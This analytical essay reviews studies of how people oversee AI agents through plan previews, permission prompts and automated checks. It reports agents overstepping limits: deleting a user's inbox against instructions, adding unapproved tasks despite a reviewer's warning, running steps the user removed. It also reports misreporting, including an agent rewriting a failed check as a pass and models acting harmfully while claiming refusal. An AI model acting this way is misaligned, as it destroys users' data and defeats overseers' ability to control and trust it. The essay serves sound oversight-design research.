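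Compliance varied a good deal between models. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, while two DeepSeek models often wrote one before looking at the code. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and another model still carried it out in some runs. So when a preview lets users edit the plan, deleting a step may not stop the agent from doing it.

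Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as a long run fills up with file contents and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance in one model and left it about the same in the other three, while success rates rose for all four. Designers can easily try this, though it still depends on the model following the plan.

Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may keep to plans better. Where Abdo and Brom could trace the model behind their logs, it was Claude Opus 5, which is more recent. They measured departures from plans by their effects on files. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the files in the working folder with an earlier inventory. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The sync program caused six of these, and a helper agent acting on its own initiative caused only one.

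This is consistent with the low figures from Oota and colleagues, since an agent can skip or reorder steps while changing only the files it declared. For someone approving deletions, the files matter more than the order of the steps. But 11 is probably too low, because the agent was checking its own work. Abdo and Brom found further undeclared changes in checks that the agent had recorded as clean.

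Asking the agent to promise to follow the rules adds little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models made this promise in every run, then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9–6.2% of runs. Because the models always made the promise, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

### The inbox deletion: an instruction is not a block

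In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Summer Yue's own computer, deleted more than 200 of her emails after she had told it to wait. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she had asked for a preview, telling the agent to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it began deleting messages when she connected it to her main one.

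Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which the agent runs mail commands in a terminal, including one meant to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Meanwhile, Yue was asking it what it was doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the cause was context compaction. When a long session fills the model's context, the software compresses the earlier part, and in this case the instruction to wait was lost. However, Gizmodo reported that the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible apology whatever happened. On either account, the only safeguard for the inbox was an instruction that the software could lose or the model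 could fail to follow.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily enforced. Software can enforce a limit by blocking the action. In *SemaClaw* (2026), when the agent requests a tool that needs consent, the surrounding program pauses and runs the call only if the user approves it. The call can't run without approval even if the model has lost all its instructions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write code, using software that scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses before running it if it finds any.

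A block stops an agent only on the routes it covers. Yue's agent used terminal commands, so a block on the delete button in a mail app would have done nothing. She would have needed a block on the terminal commands, or a login that let the agent read mail but not delete it. A buyer can test for a block by telling the agent to delete something from a disposable account without asking first. If the software enforces approval, the approval request will still appear.

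### Holding the agent to the preview

The most direct remedy is to save what the user approved and run exactly that, which works well when the user approved an exact list of changes. The firm's software could save the 1,840 file names and delete only those files, much as Terraform can apply a saved plan. Saving a plan written in prose helps less, because "delete the old files" is just as vague when the agent carries it out.

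Running a fixed plan also prevents the agent from adapting. Oota and colleagues tested an agent that wrote a complete plan and carried it out without revision. It succeeded on 52–56% of the household tasks, depending on the model, while an agent that could revise the remaining steps as it went succeeded on 55–66%. On software repairs, however, the fixed plan did better with two of the three models. Letting an agent revise its plan is therefore not always worth making the preview less accurate, and a designer should measure both effects on the tasks the agent will do.

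A saved plan should expire when what it describes has changed. Before deleting a file, the software can compare it with a record made during the preview, and ask the user again if the two differ. Abdo and Brom's check used file sizes and modification times, and it stopped one round of work because the sync program had changed the times on two files whose sizes had not changed. They suggest comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), but haven't tested this.

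The check should cover only the files that the plan affects, because a busy office would never get its files cleared if any change in the shared folder cancelled the approval. Some relevant changes don't show up in the files. For example, if the dispute over the Ostrow lease began the day after the manager approved the plan, every file would still match. A time limit on approvals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

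Software can stop and ask for approval again when a step departs from the plan, but it first has to detect the departure. This is easy when the plan lists files and hard when it is loosely worded. Wang built a check that compares each call with the approved tool, command, session and expiry time. Applied to the records of the 20 commit runs, it would have stopped only one of the nine bad commits, in which the agent had added a second command to the approved one. It would have missed the other eight because the command matched the approved one and the hook caused the damage.

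The answer to a new request needs to be unambiguous too. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, took a vague reply about other changes as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and went ahead within two minutes. A button for each option would have avoided the confusion. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems also distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, when a manager refuses one command for deleting a file, the agent may try another.

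Showing the real command or arguments beside the summary helps people spot misleading descriptions. What a model writes can differ sharply from what it does. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text, so someone who read only the text would have thought it had declined. The share ranged from none for one model to about half for another.

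The manager of an accounting firm is unlikely to know what `-mtime +1095` means. For common commands, ordinary software could translate it into "last changed more than 1,095 days ago", which would reveal the rule that all of the firm's earlier previews left out. A designer also needs a run on a copy, because arguments can't reveal a hook or anything a tool does without declaring it.

A report of planned against actual changes catches some of what gets past the other remedies:

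```
Planned deletions:                            1,840
  carried out:                                1,836
  not carried out (file open elsewhere):          4
Deletions outside the approved list:              3
```

Readers should check the last line first, and the full report should name the three files. Ordinary software, not the agent, should produce the report. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the main agent recorded that an undeclared change had stopped the work, then seconds later ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The original entry survived only because the script edited the wrong row. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a stricter system for code, in which software checks every commit against the written specification and blocks the work if they don't match.

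Such a report covers only the places that the software monitors. Abdo and Brom's check covered only the working folder, so it missed the scratch files and downloads that the agents left elsewhere. The report also arrives after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop an email or a payment. For file deletions, the firm can reduce this problem by having the agent move the files to a holding folder, and deleting them permanently only after someone has read the report.

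## What people catch when they review a whole plan

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still do the wrong thing if the plan is wrong. The person who approves the plan is supposed to catch such mistakes. In a study of 248 participants recruited online, He and colleagues used six everyday tasks to test whether people do. Participants who all saw the same six plans trusted the flawed ones as often as the correct ones. This is discouraging, but the flaws were unusual, so the result doesn't show that people miss every kind of mistake.

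### Six tasks and four groups

The tasks were two currency exchanges, a credit card payment, a television repair, some alarms, two flights and a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation.

He and colleagues studied four groups of 60 to 64 people, varying independently whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent worked. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and intervening meant approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

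The researchers rated each plan, including the edited ones, on this scale:

- **5:** covers every requirement and gives all the necessary details
- **4:** covers the requirements, but a detail is missing or wrong
- **3:** covers the requirements, but at least one step points to the wrong action
- **2:** covers the requirements, but breaks the system's formatting rules
- **1:** does not cover the requirements

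Calibrated trust here means trusting a plan rated 5 and distrusting any other. A group's score is the share of its members whose trust was calibrated, so a score of 0.20 on a flawed plan means a fifth of the group distrusted it. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring group to the highest.

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust | Average rating after editing | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
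| Currency exchanges | 2: one step contains two transactions | 0.11–0.27 | 2.3–2.4 | 0–13% |
| Card payment | 3: no step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 2.9 | 66–78% |
| Television repair | 3: the last step matches none of the agent's actions | 0.03–0.10 | 2.7–2.9 | 36–52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 0.80–0.97 | 4.3–4.8 | 75–95% |
| Flights | 5 | 0.82–0.90 | 4.6–4.8 | 90–98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 4.6–4.7 | 3–23% |

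People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, which would explain why they judged correct plans well and flawed plans badly. In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone judged the same six plans. On average, 87% of them trusted a flawed plan, and 87% trusted a correct one. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would have scored 0.50, and these two groups scored 0.51 and 0.50.

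### Editing did more harm than good

Gaole He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people think critically, much as debugging does. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. But the trust of those who could edit was no better calibrated than other participants' trust, and on the alarm task it was worse.

Editing raised the average rating of the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but lowered the ratings of all three correct plans and of the television repair plan. On the alarm task, this also made the results worse. The agent set the alarms correctly for 89–95% of the people who couldn't edit the plan, but for only 75–82% of those who could. Participants pressed the button for deleting a step 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Deleting a step also removed everything beneath it, which may explain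 some of the harm.

People who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. Their doubt wasn't concentrated on the flawed plans, where it would have been useful. One participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### How visible the flaws were

All three flaws concerned the way this particular agent worked, and a sensible reader could easily have missed them.

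In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under one top-level step, but the agent performed only one action per top-level step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and could have fixed the plan by splitting the step in two, but only about 12% of those who could edit the plan got a correct outcome. Ordinary software could check for this fault every time, so there is little reason to make a person look for it.

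In the repair task, the user asked the agent to book a repair and "tell me the reservation number". The plan's last step was to send the user that number. He and colleagues counted this as a flaw because the agent had no action for sending it. In their example run, the agent submitted a second repair request instead. A reviewer could have found the problem by comparing the plan with a list of the available actions, but the last step would have looked right to anyone who compared it only with the request.

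The card payment plan raises a doubt about the measure. The user had given only the last five digits of the credit card, and the plan lacked a step to find the rest. Even so, the outcome was correct for 78% of the people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene. Most people who trusted this plan to give a correct outcome were therefore right, but they scored 0 for trusting it.

The trip to Japan went wrong in the opposite way. Its plan was correct. Under the plan, the agent would show the user possible itineraries and ask them to choose. When the agent ran alone, it chose an itinerary itself, usually one that didn't fit the request, and only 3–6% of outcomes were correct, compared with 22–23% when people could intervene during the run. The people who had trusted the plan still scored 1. The problem was fidelity, which they couldn't have detected by reading the plan more carefully. Across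 all the tasks, the agent got a wrong result from about a third of the plans rated 5.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't spot technical defects in a plausible plan. It is much weaker evidence about misunderstandings, such as an agent deleting files the user wanted moved, because none of the plans contained one. Participants were also handling somebody else's errands, so they couldn't know as much about the owner of a simulated credit card as the manager of the accounting firm knows about its clients.

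People in a small pilot study had rated all three tasks with flawed plans as high-risk and all three with correct plans as low-risk. Participants trusted a plan less when they saw more risk in the task, so they might have caught even fewer flaws in tasks that seemed harmless. The study didn't test this, because none of its low-risk tasks had a flawed plan.

The other is the age of the model. GPT-3.5's mistakes are only of historical interest, and agents in late 2026 would handle most of these tasks without trouble. People's readiness to trust a tidy plan has probably changed less. But a stronger model may make rarer and subtler mistakes, so today's reviewers might not catch the same share.

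### Later experiments with stronger models

The closest successor is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 214 people. It used GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-3.5 but well behind current models. Participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the draft each plan produced. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a reorganisation of council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Each error carried through to the draft, and the researchers checked whether participants' written feedback identified it.

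Feedback was less accurate on the three flawed plans than on the two sound ones. This supports the earlier result, and here a reader could find the errors without knowing how the system worked. But participants may have found the errors in the draft. Of 12 other people who did some of the tasks while thinking aloud, five concentrated on the draft first, four read the plan first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Someone reviewing a real preview has no draft to consult, which probably makes the job harder.

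Ghosh and colleagues also tested questions meant to make people think before giving their final judgement. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed. People asked about assumptions gave more accurate feedback than people asked the what-if question, but their feedback was not significantly more accurate than that of people asked no question.

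Even this result is uncertain, because a second analysis in the same paper contradicts it. In that analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions more than halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. Feedback is also more accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. Accidentally swapping the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers would produce both reversals. The paper doesn't mention such a mistake, so designers should not yet rely on either analysis.

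Kumar and colleagues studied 24 spreadsheet users working with a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each person did one task with a plan mode and a similar one without it. Only 10 of the 24 made any change to the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange it. The finished workbooks were similar with and without plan mode. With it, people took longer (10.4 minutes on average, against 8.8) but needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards.

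The study can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the researchers planted no flaws and the tasks were matters of taste, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film. On average, participants stated 4.1 requirements in answer to the agent's questions and only 0.7 after seeing the plan. They might have stated some of the 4.1 after seeing the plan if the agent hadn't asked first. Still, a designer who wants to learn what users want should probably work on the agent's questions before working on the plan.

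*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares ways for people to direct and restructure a plan, so it is also more about control than detection.

Studies of finished work suggest that plans are hard to check partly because they normally show no visible failures, such as a failed test, since the agent hasn't done the work yet. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified faulty code when a test visibly failed, but often missed defects that no test revealed, and remained confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise found that people missed small but important errors in records of a computer-using agent's work.

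### Why rejecting 39% of plans is not catching 39% of mistakes

Figures from everyday use look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely, and suspects that many approve prompts by reflex.

That reading is plausible, because someone who pressed "approve" out of habit would not turn down two plans in five. A plan also arrives when the user is already thinking about the job, and they can discuss it in ordinary language. Prompts interrupt the work, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds a day.

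But part of the gap may come from what users are reviewing rather than how closely they review it. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve. Users also tend to ask for a plan when a job is complicated or unclear, so they have more to object to. Anthropic published the figures while explaining why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

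Users may reject a plan without having found a mistake in it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to comment on a plan's weaknesses before they approve it, for example by asking the agent to split a broad step or define what "complete" means. Anthropic doesn't explain whether such requests count as rejections. If they do, the 39% includes sound plans that users wanted to improve. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it changed their minds about what they want. Plans are useful in all these cases, but these rejections don't show whether users notice dangerous steps.

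The arithmetic shows how little the figure reveals. Suppose users review 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed, and reject 39:

| Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 100% | 19 |
| 8 | 31 | 40% | 31 |
| 0 | 39 | 0% | 39 |

Users would get roughly the middle row's results by rejecting plans at random. The table counts every rejection of a sound plan as a false alarm, although the user may simply have wanted something else. Nobody can tell which row is correct without knowing which plans were flawed. For permission prompts, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a separate trial with 1,053 testers, so it knew what they should have rejected, but it reports no such trial for plans.

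In an experiment by He and colleagues, 86% of participants who could edit the plans changed at least one, but only about 12% got the agent to make both currency exchanges. A company that recorded only the edits would have concluded that its reviewers were paying close attention.

### Whether plan modes still help people understand the work

Programmers disagree about whether plan modes are still worth using as models improve. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends beginning every session in plan mode. It argues that without a written plan, reviewers first see the work as a finished diff, when changing it is slow. Pocock, in *An Introduction To Plan Mode*, recommends plan mode as a way to test assumptions before the agent writes any code. Cline, which makes a coding agent with separate planning and acting phases, argues in *Why human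 intent matters more as AI capabilities grow* that a more capable model still can't supply the user's intentions.

Anthropic and Cline are promoting their own products, but some independent developers agree with them. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan whenever a request is vague, before the agent "spends a ton of tokens doing it". Another finds code much less tiring to review when they have specified exactly how to build it. Park and colleagues found developers who had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps. This seems a promising way to catch flaws in plans that look plausible, because a disagreement gives the reviewer a specific point to check.

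*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) gives the most detailed case against plan modes. Nadeem once believed the opposite and built Nuanced, a coding app that talked through a project with the user, wrote a long specification and then carried it out. The app failed. Nadeem argues that plans used to both give the agent precise instructions and help people understand what they were building. Better models need fewer instructions, so the first purpose is disappearing. Helping people understand matters more than ever, but Nadeem thinks plan modes do it badly.

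Nuanced's users had little interest in its specifications, and Nadeem's own eyes "kept glazing over". The company added a guided tour of the important parts, but this added more text to the screen. Nadeem also came to think that the app separated planning from building too sharply, since people often learn what they want by trying something and looking at the result. Some of Kumar and colleagues' participants also liked to work this way, refining a workbook as they went, and they were less enthusiastic about plan mode than the others.

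Kellogg (2026) argues in *Plan Mode Is A Trap* that plan mode feels good to use but tempts people into needless complexity. The finding that people praised editing controls they hardly used fits the first claim. The workbooks made with plan mode were, if anything, simpler, which doesn't support the second.

AI Engineer's *Software Engineering Is Becoming Plan and Review* (2026), based on a talk by the software founder Louis Knight-Webb, predicts that engineers will spend more time specifying tasks and reviewing results as agents take over the coding. Nadeem could accept that and still reject plan modes, because planning a job is different from reading a plan for it. The developer who found code easier to review had specified the work personally. Someone who skims an agent's ten-page plan has done much less of the thinking and may not understand the work as well.

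As models improve, reviewers also find flaws less often, because fewer plans have them. Suppose a reviewer catches one flaw in eight, close to the rate for the currency task. The reviewer would find a flaw about once every 16 plans if half of all plans were flawed, but only about once every 160 if one in 20 were. Few people would keep reading carefully when they find flaws so rarely, and anyone who runs several agents at once has more plans to read.

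This argument applies to mistakes a better model can avoid, but not to facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the accounting firm's dispute over the Ostrow lease, or to choices that depend on the user's taste. Nadeem is persuasive about long specifications but gives less reason to abandon short plans when a request is ambiguous. Both sides rely mostly on experience, though. The experiments by He, Ghosh, Kumar and their colleagues measured trust, feedback and finished work, but none tested whether reading a plan helped people predict what an agent would do.

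## What people catch when they approve actions one at a time, and how often to ask them

In a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, people who were asked for permission approved a dangerous command about six times in seven, even though a single action should be easier to judge than a plan. People did much better in a smaller study of everyday tasks, where they refused more than half of the actions that went beyond the request.

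### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

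The testers refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
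| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers along with the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of less than one percentage point, because the testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, without the routine ones, but the trial didn't test that.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but people who click without reading also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, part of the fall may come from more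 of these people seeing the command late.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check, which is a serious gap. The test environment may also have affected the result. Testers had nothing of their own to lose and might have assumed the files were disposable, but people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

Evidence from real work also favours the automated check. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which to use, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. Also, a model graded the harm.

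Anthropic used these results to justify changing the default in Claude Code. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used the automated check instead of asking about each action. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison agreed the check was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

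In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so users' settings are more revealing than the approval rate. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

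*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The software described every action in plain words.

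Participants used one of three permission designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
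|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model decides when to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who were asked to approve each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). They also approved 94% of the required actions, so they weren't catching overreach by refusing everything. Much of the overreach they let through was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of overreaching actions. Many people would be glad to have an assistant check their flight, so approving overreach isn't always a mistake. But a third of them also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

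The model in the second design sent all seven overreaching actions to participants for approval, and they still approved 46% of them. When an automated check leaves the decision to a person, its effectiveness depends on that person's answer. Claude Code's check normally blocks a risky action and leaves the agent to find a safer alternative. If it had passed every suspicious command to the user instead, its 89% would have been only an upper limit, because users could have approved some of those commands.

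Standing rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because people rarely used them to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this design, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

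Some people also changed their minds. When questioned before the task, some participants had said the assistant should never take certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant was later asked to approve an action similar to one they had ruled out, and they approved 24.

It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved so much of what they saw. Those who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the people who were prompted may have been more willing to approve from the start. Setting rules may also have made people feel protected, but Yan didn't test that. After correction for multiple comparisons, standing rules differed significantly in blocking from approving every action, but not from the model-based design. People reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a buyer can't take that feeling as evidence of protection.

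Narrower rules might work better. The manager of the accounting firm would probably hesitate to forbid all email, but could easily forbid the agent to email anyone outside the firm while it clears old files. The manager would then have decided about those emails in advance, whereas "ask before sending email" leaves the decision for later.

### Why the two results differ so much

Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, while people who approved every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of the overreach. The studies differ in at least five ways that could explain this:

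| Difference | Anthropic | Yan | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad actions | One prompt per session | 7 of 18 actions | Untested |
| Session length | More than 50 prompts in some sessions | 18 prompts | Detection fell in longer sessions, but was already low early on |
| Wording | Shell commands | Plain descriptions | Untested |
| Participants | Professional testers | People without software backgrounds | Untested |
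| Main job | A coding study | Supervising the assistant | Untested |

Session length can't explain most of the gap, because testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. The share of bad actions seems a more promising explanation, since people who rarely find a problem have little reason to keep reading carefully, as with plans.

The wording may matter just as much. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Even an expert may not be able to tell what such a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. By contrast, anyone can understand "Read your private messages". But Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so technical language may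 explain less of the gap than it seems to.

One would expect professional testers to do better with shell commands than other people, so their low score is more surprising. But they may not all have been programmers. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers".

The participants' main task could also explain much of the difference between the studies. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, and gave them nothing else to do. In a coding study, a permission prompt interrupts the participant's work. The accounting firm's manager would probably be interrupted in the same way, answering prompts between phone calls.

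Divided attention and the rarity of bad actions seem to me the most likely explanations, but neither study varied them separately. An experiment could start by showing the same actions to similar people both as raw commands and in plain words. Until someone runs one, a buyer shouldn't expect a 60% detection rate in ordinary use, where probably far fewer than two in five actions are bad.

### How attention fades

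Habituation was a problem for computer security long before AI agents. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling after that. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that people became much less likely to heed permission warnings over three weeks, though the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing appearance.

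The closest long-term evidence on AI agents comes from reviews of finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents. The reviewers approved 30% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 37% in the second, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

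Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust good code would not necessarily inspect it less. But companies updated the agents during the study, so the code may have improved, and reviewers write fewer comments on better code because there is less to criticise. They had no measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

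Practitioners describe some loss of attention themselves. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work with coding agents, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers:

| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
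| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Nearly half of practitioners said they read requests carefully, yet testers caught few dangerous commands. The difference may be partly because these were two different groups, but people also tend to overestimate their own diligence, and Salerno and colleagues didn't observe anyone at work. The answers about deletion are more encouraging because they suggest that people save their attention for actions that look dangerous, though this works only if the prompt makes the danger visible.

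Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some products offer to stop asking after the user has approved several similar actions. If the user approved them because they were tired or facing a deadline, the product would permanently allow such actions based on a lapse of attention.

An attacker could exploit habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to win approval with a harmless-looking summary.

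### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

If a person can't read everything, the designer has to decide when to ask for their review. For work that can be redone, the agent can complete several steps without approval and then let the user check them. With long gaps between checks, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but very frequent checks leave the user doing almost as much work as the agent.

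Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. When something went wrong, people usually followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirmation:** the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it is wrong, they go back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake.
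3. **Correction:** they tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from there.

In one case, the agent's list of actions said it had chosen 4 July for a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who noticed this only at the end might have to wait while the agent booked everything again. Seven of the eight people were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

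Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a scheduling model. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In simplified form, the expected time to finish the job is:

```
time to confirm step j
+ chance that steps i+1 to j are all right
    × best time for the rest of the job
+ for each step m where the first error could be:
    chance that the first error is at m
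    × (diagnosis up to m + correction + redo from m to j
       + best time for the job from m onwards)
```

The program works backwards from the end of the job to choose the checks that minimize the expected total time. Steps can have different error rates, so it puts more checks around the ones most likely to fail. It spaces checks further apart when confirming takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing errors or redoing steps takes longer.

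The researchers then tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did one version of each task with intermediate checks and another with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was quicker because they had fewer steps to consider.

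The average saving probably overstates what people would save in ordinary use, because every run in the timed comparison contained an error. With the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues used, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and in those runs extra checks only take time. Agents have also improved. For a 16-step task, the model's recommended schedule is a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but a single check at the end if it gets 99% right.

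### A simple rule for the gap between checks

A designer can get a rough answer without the full model. Let c be the time one check takes, p the chance of an error at each step, r the time to redo one step, and k the number of steps between checks. Checking costs c/k per step. An error falls, on average, about halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo roughly k/2 steps. This gives:

```
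time per step = c/k + p × r × k/2
best k        = √(2c / (p × r))
```

Suppose a check takes 8 seconds, the agent makes an error in 2% of steps, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The best gap between checks is then √(16 / 0.4), or about six steps. The error rate is invented, but the 8 seconds is close to the average time Yan's participants spent on each prompt when they approved every action, and the 20 seconds is Zhou and colleagues' figure for a shopping step.

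| Steps between checks | Checking and redoing, per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 seconds |
| 3 | 3.3 seconds |
| 6 | 2.5 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 seconds |
| 20 | 4.4 seconds |

The exact number of steps between checks matters less than avoiding the extremes. Checking every ten steps takes only about 10% more time than checking every six, but checking every step takes more than three times as long as checking every six. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so it doubles only when the error rate falls to a quarter.

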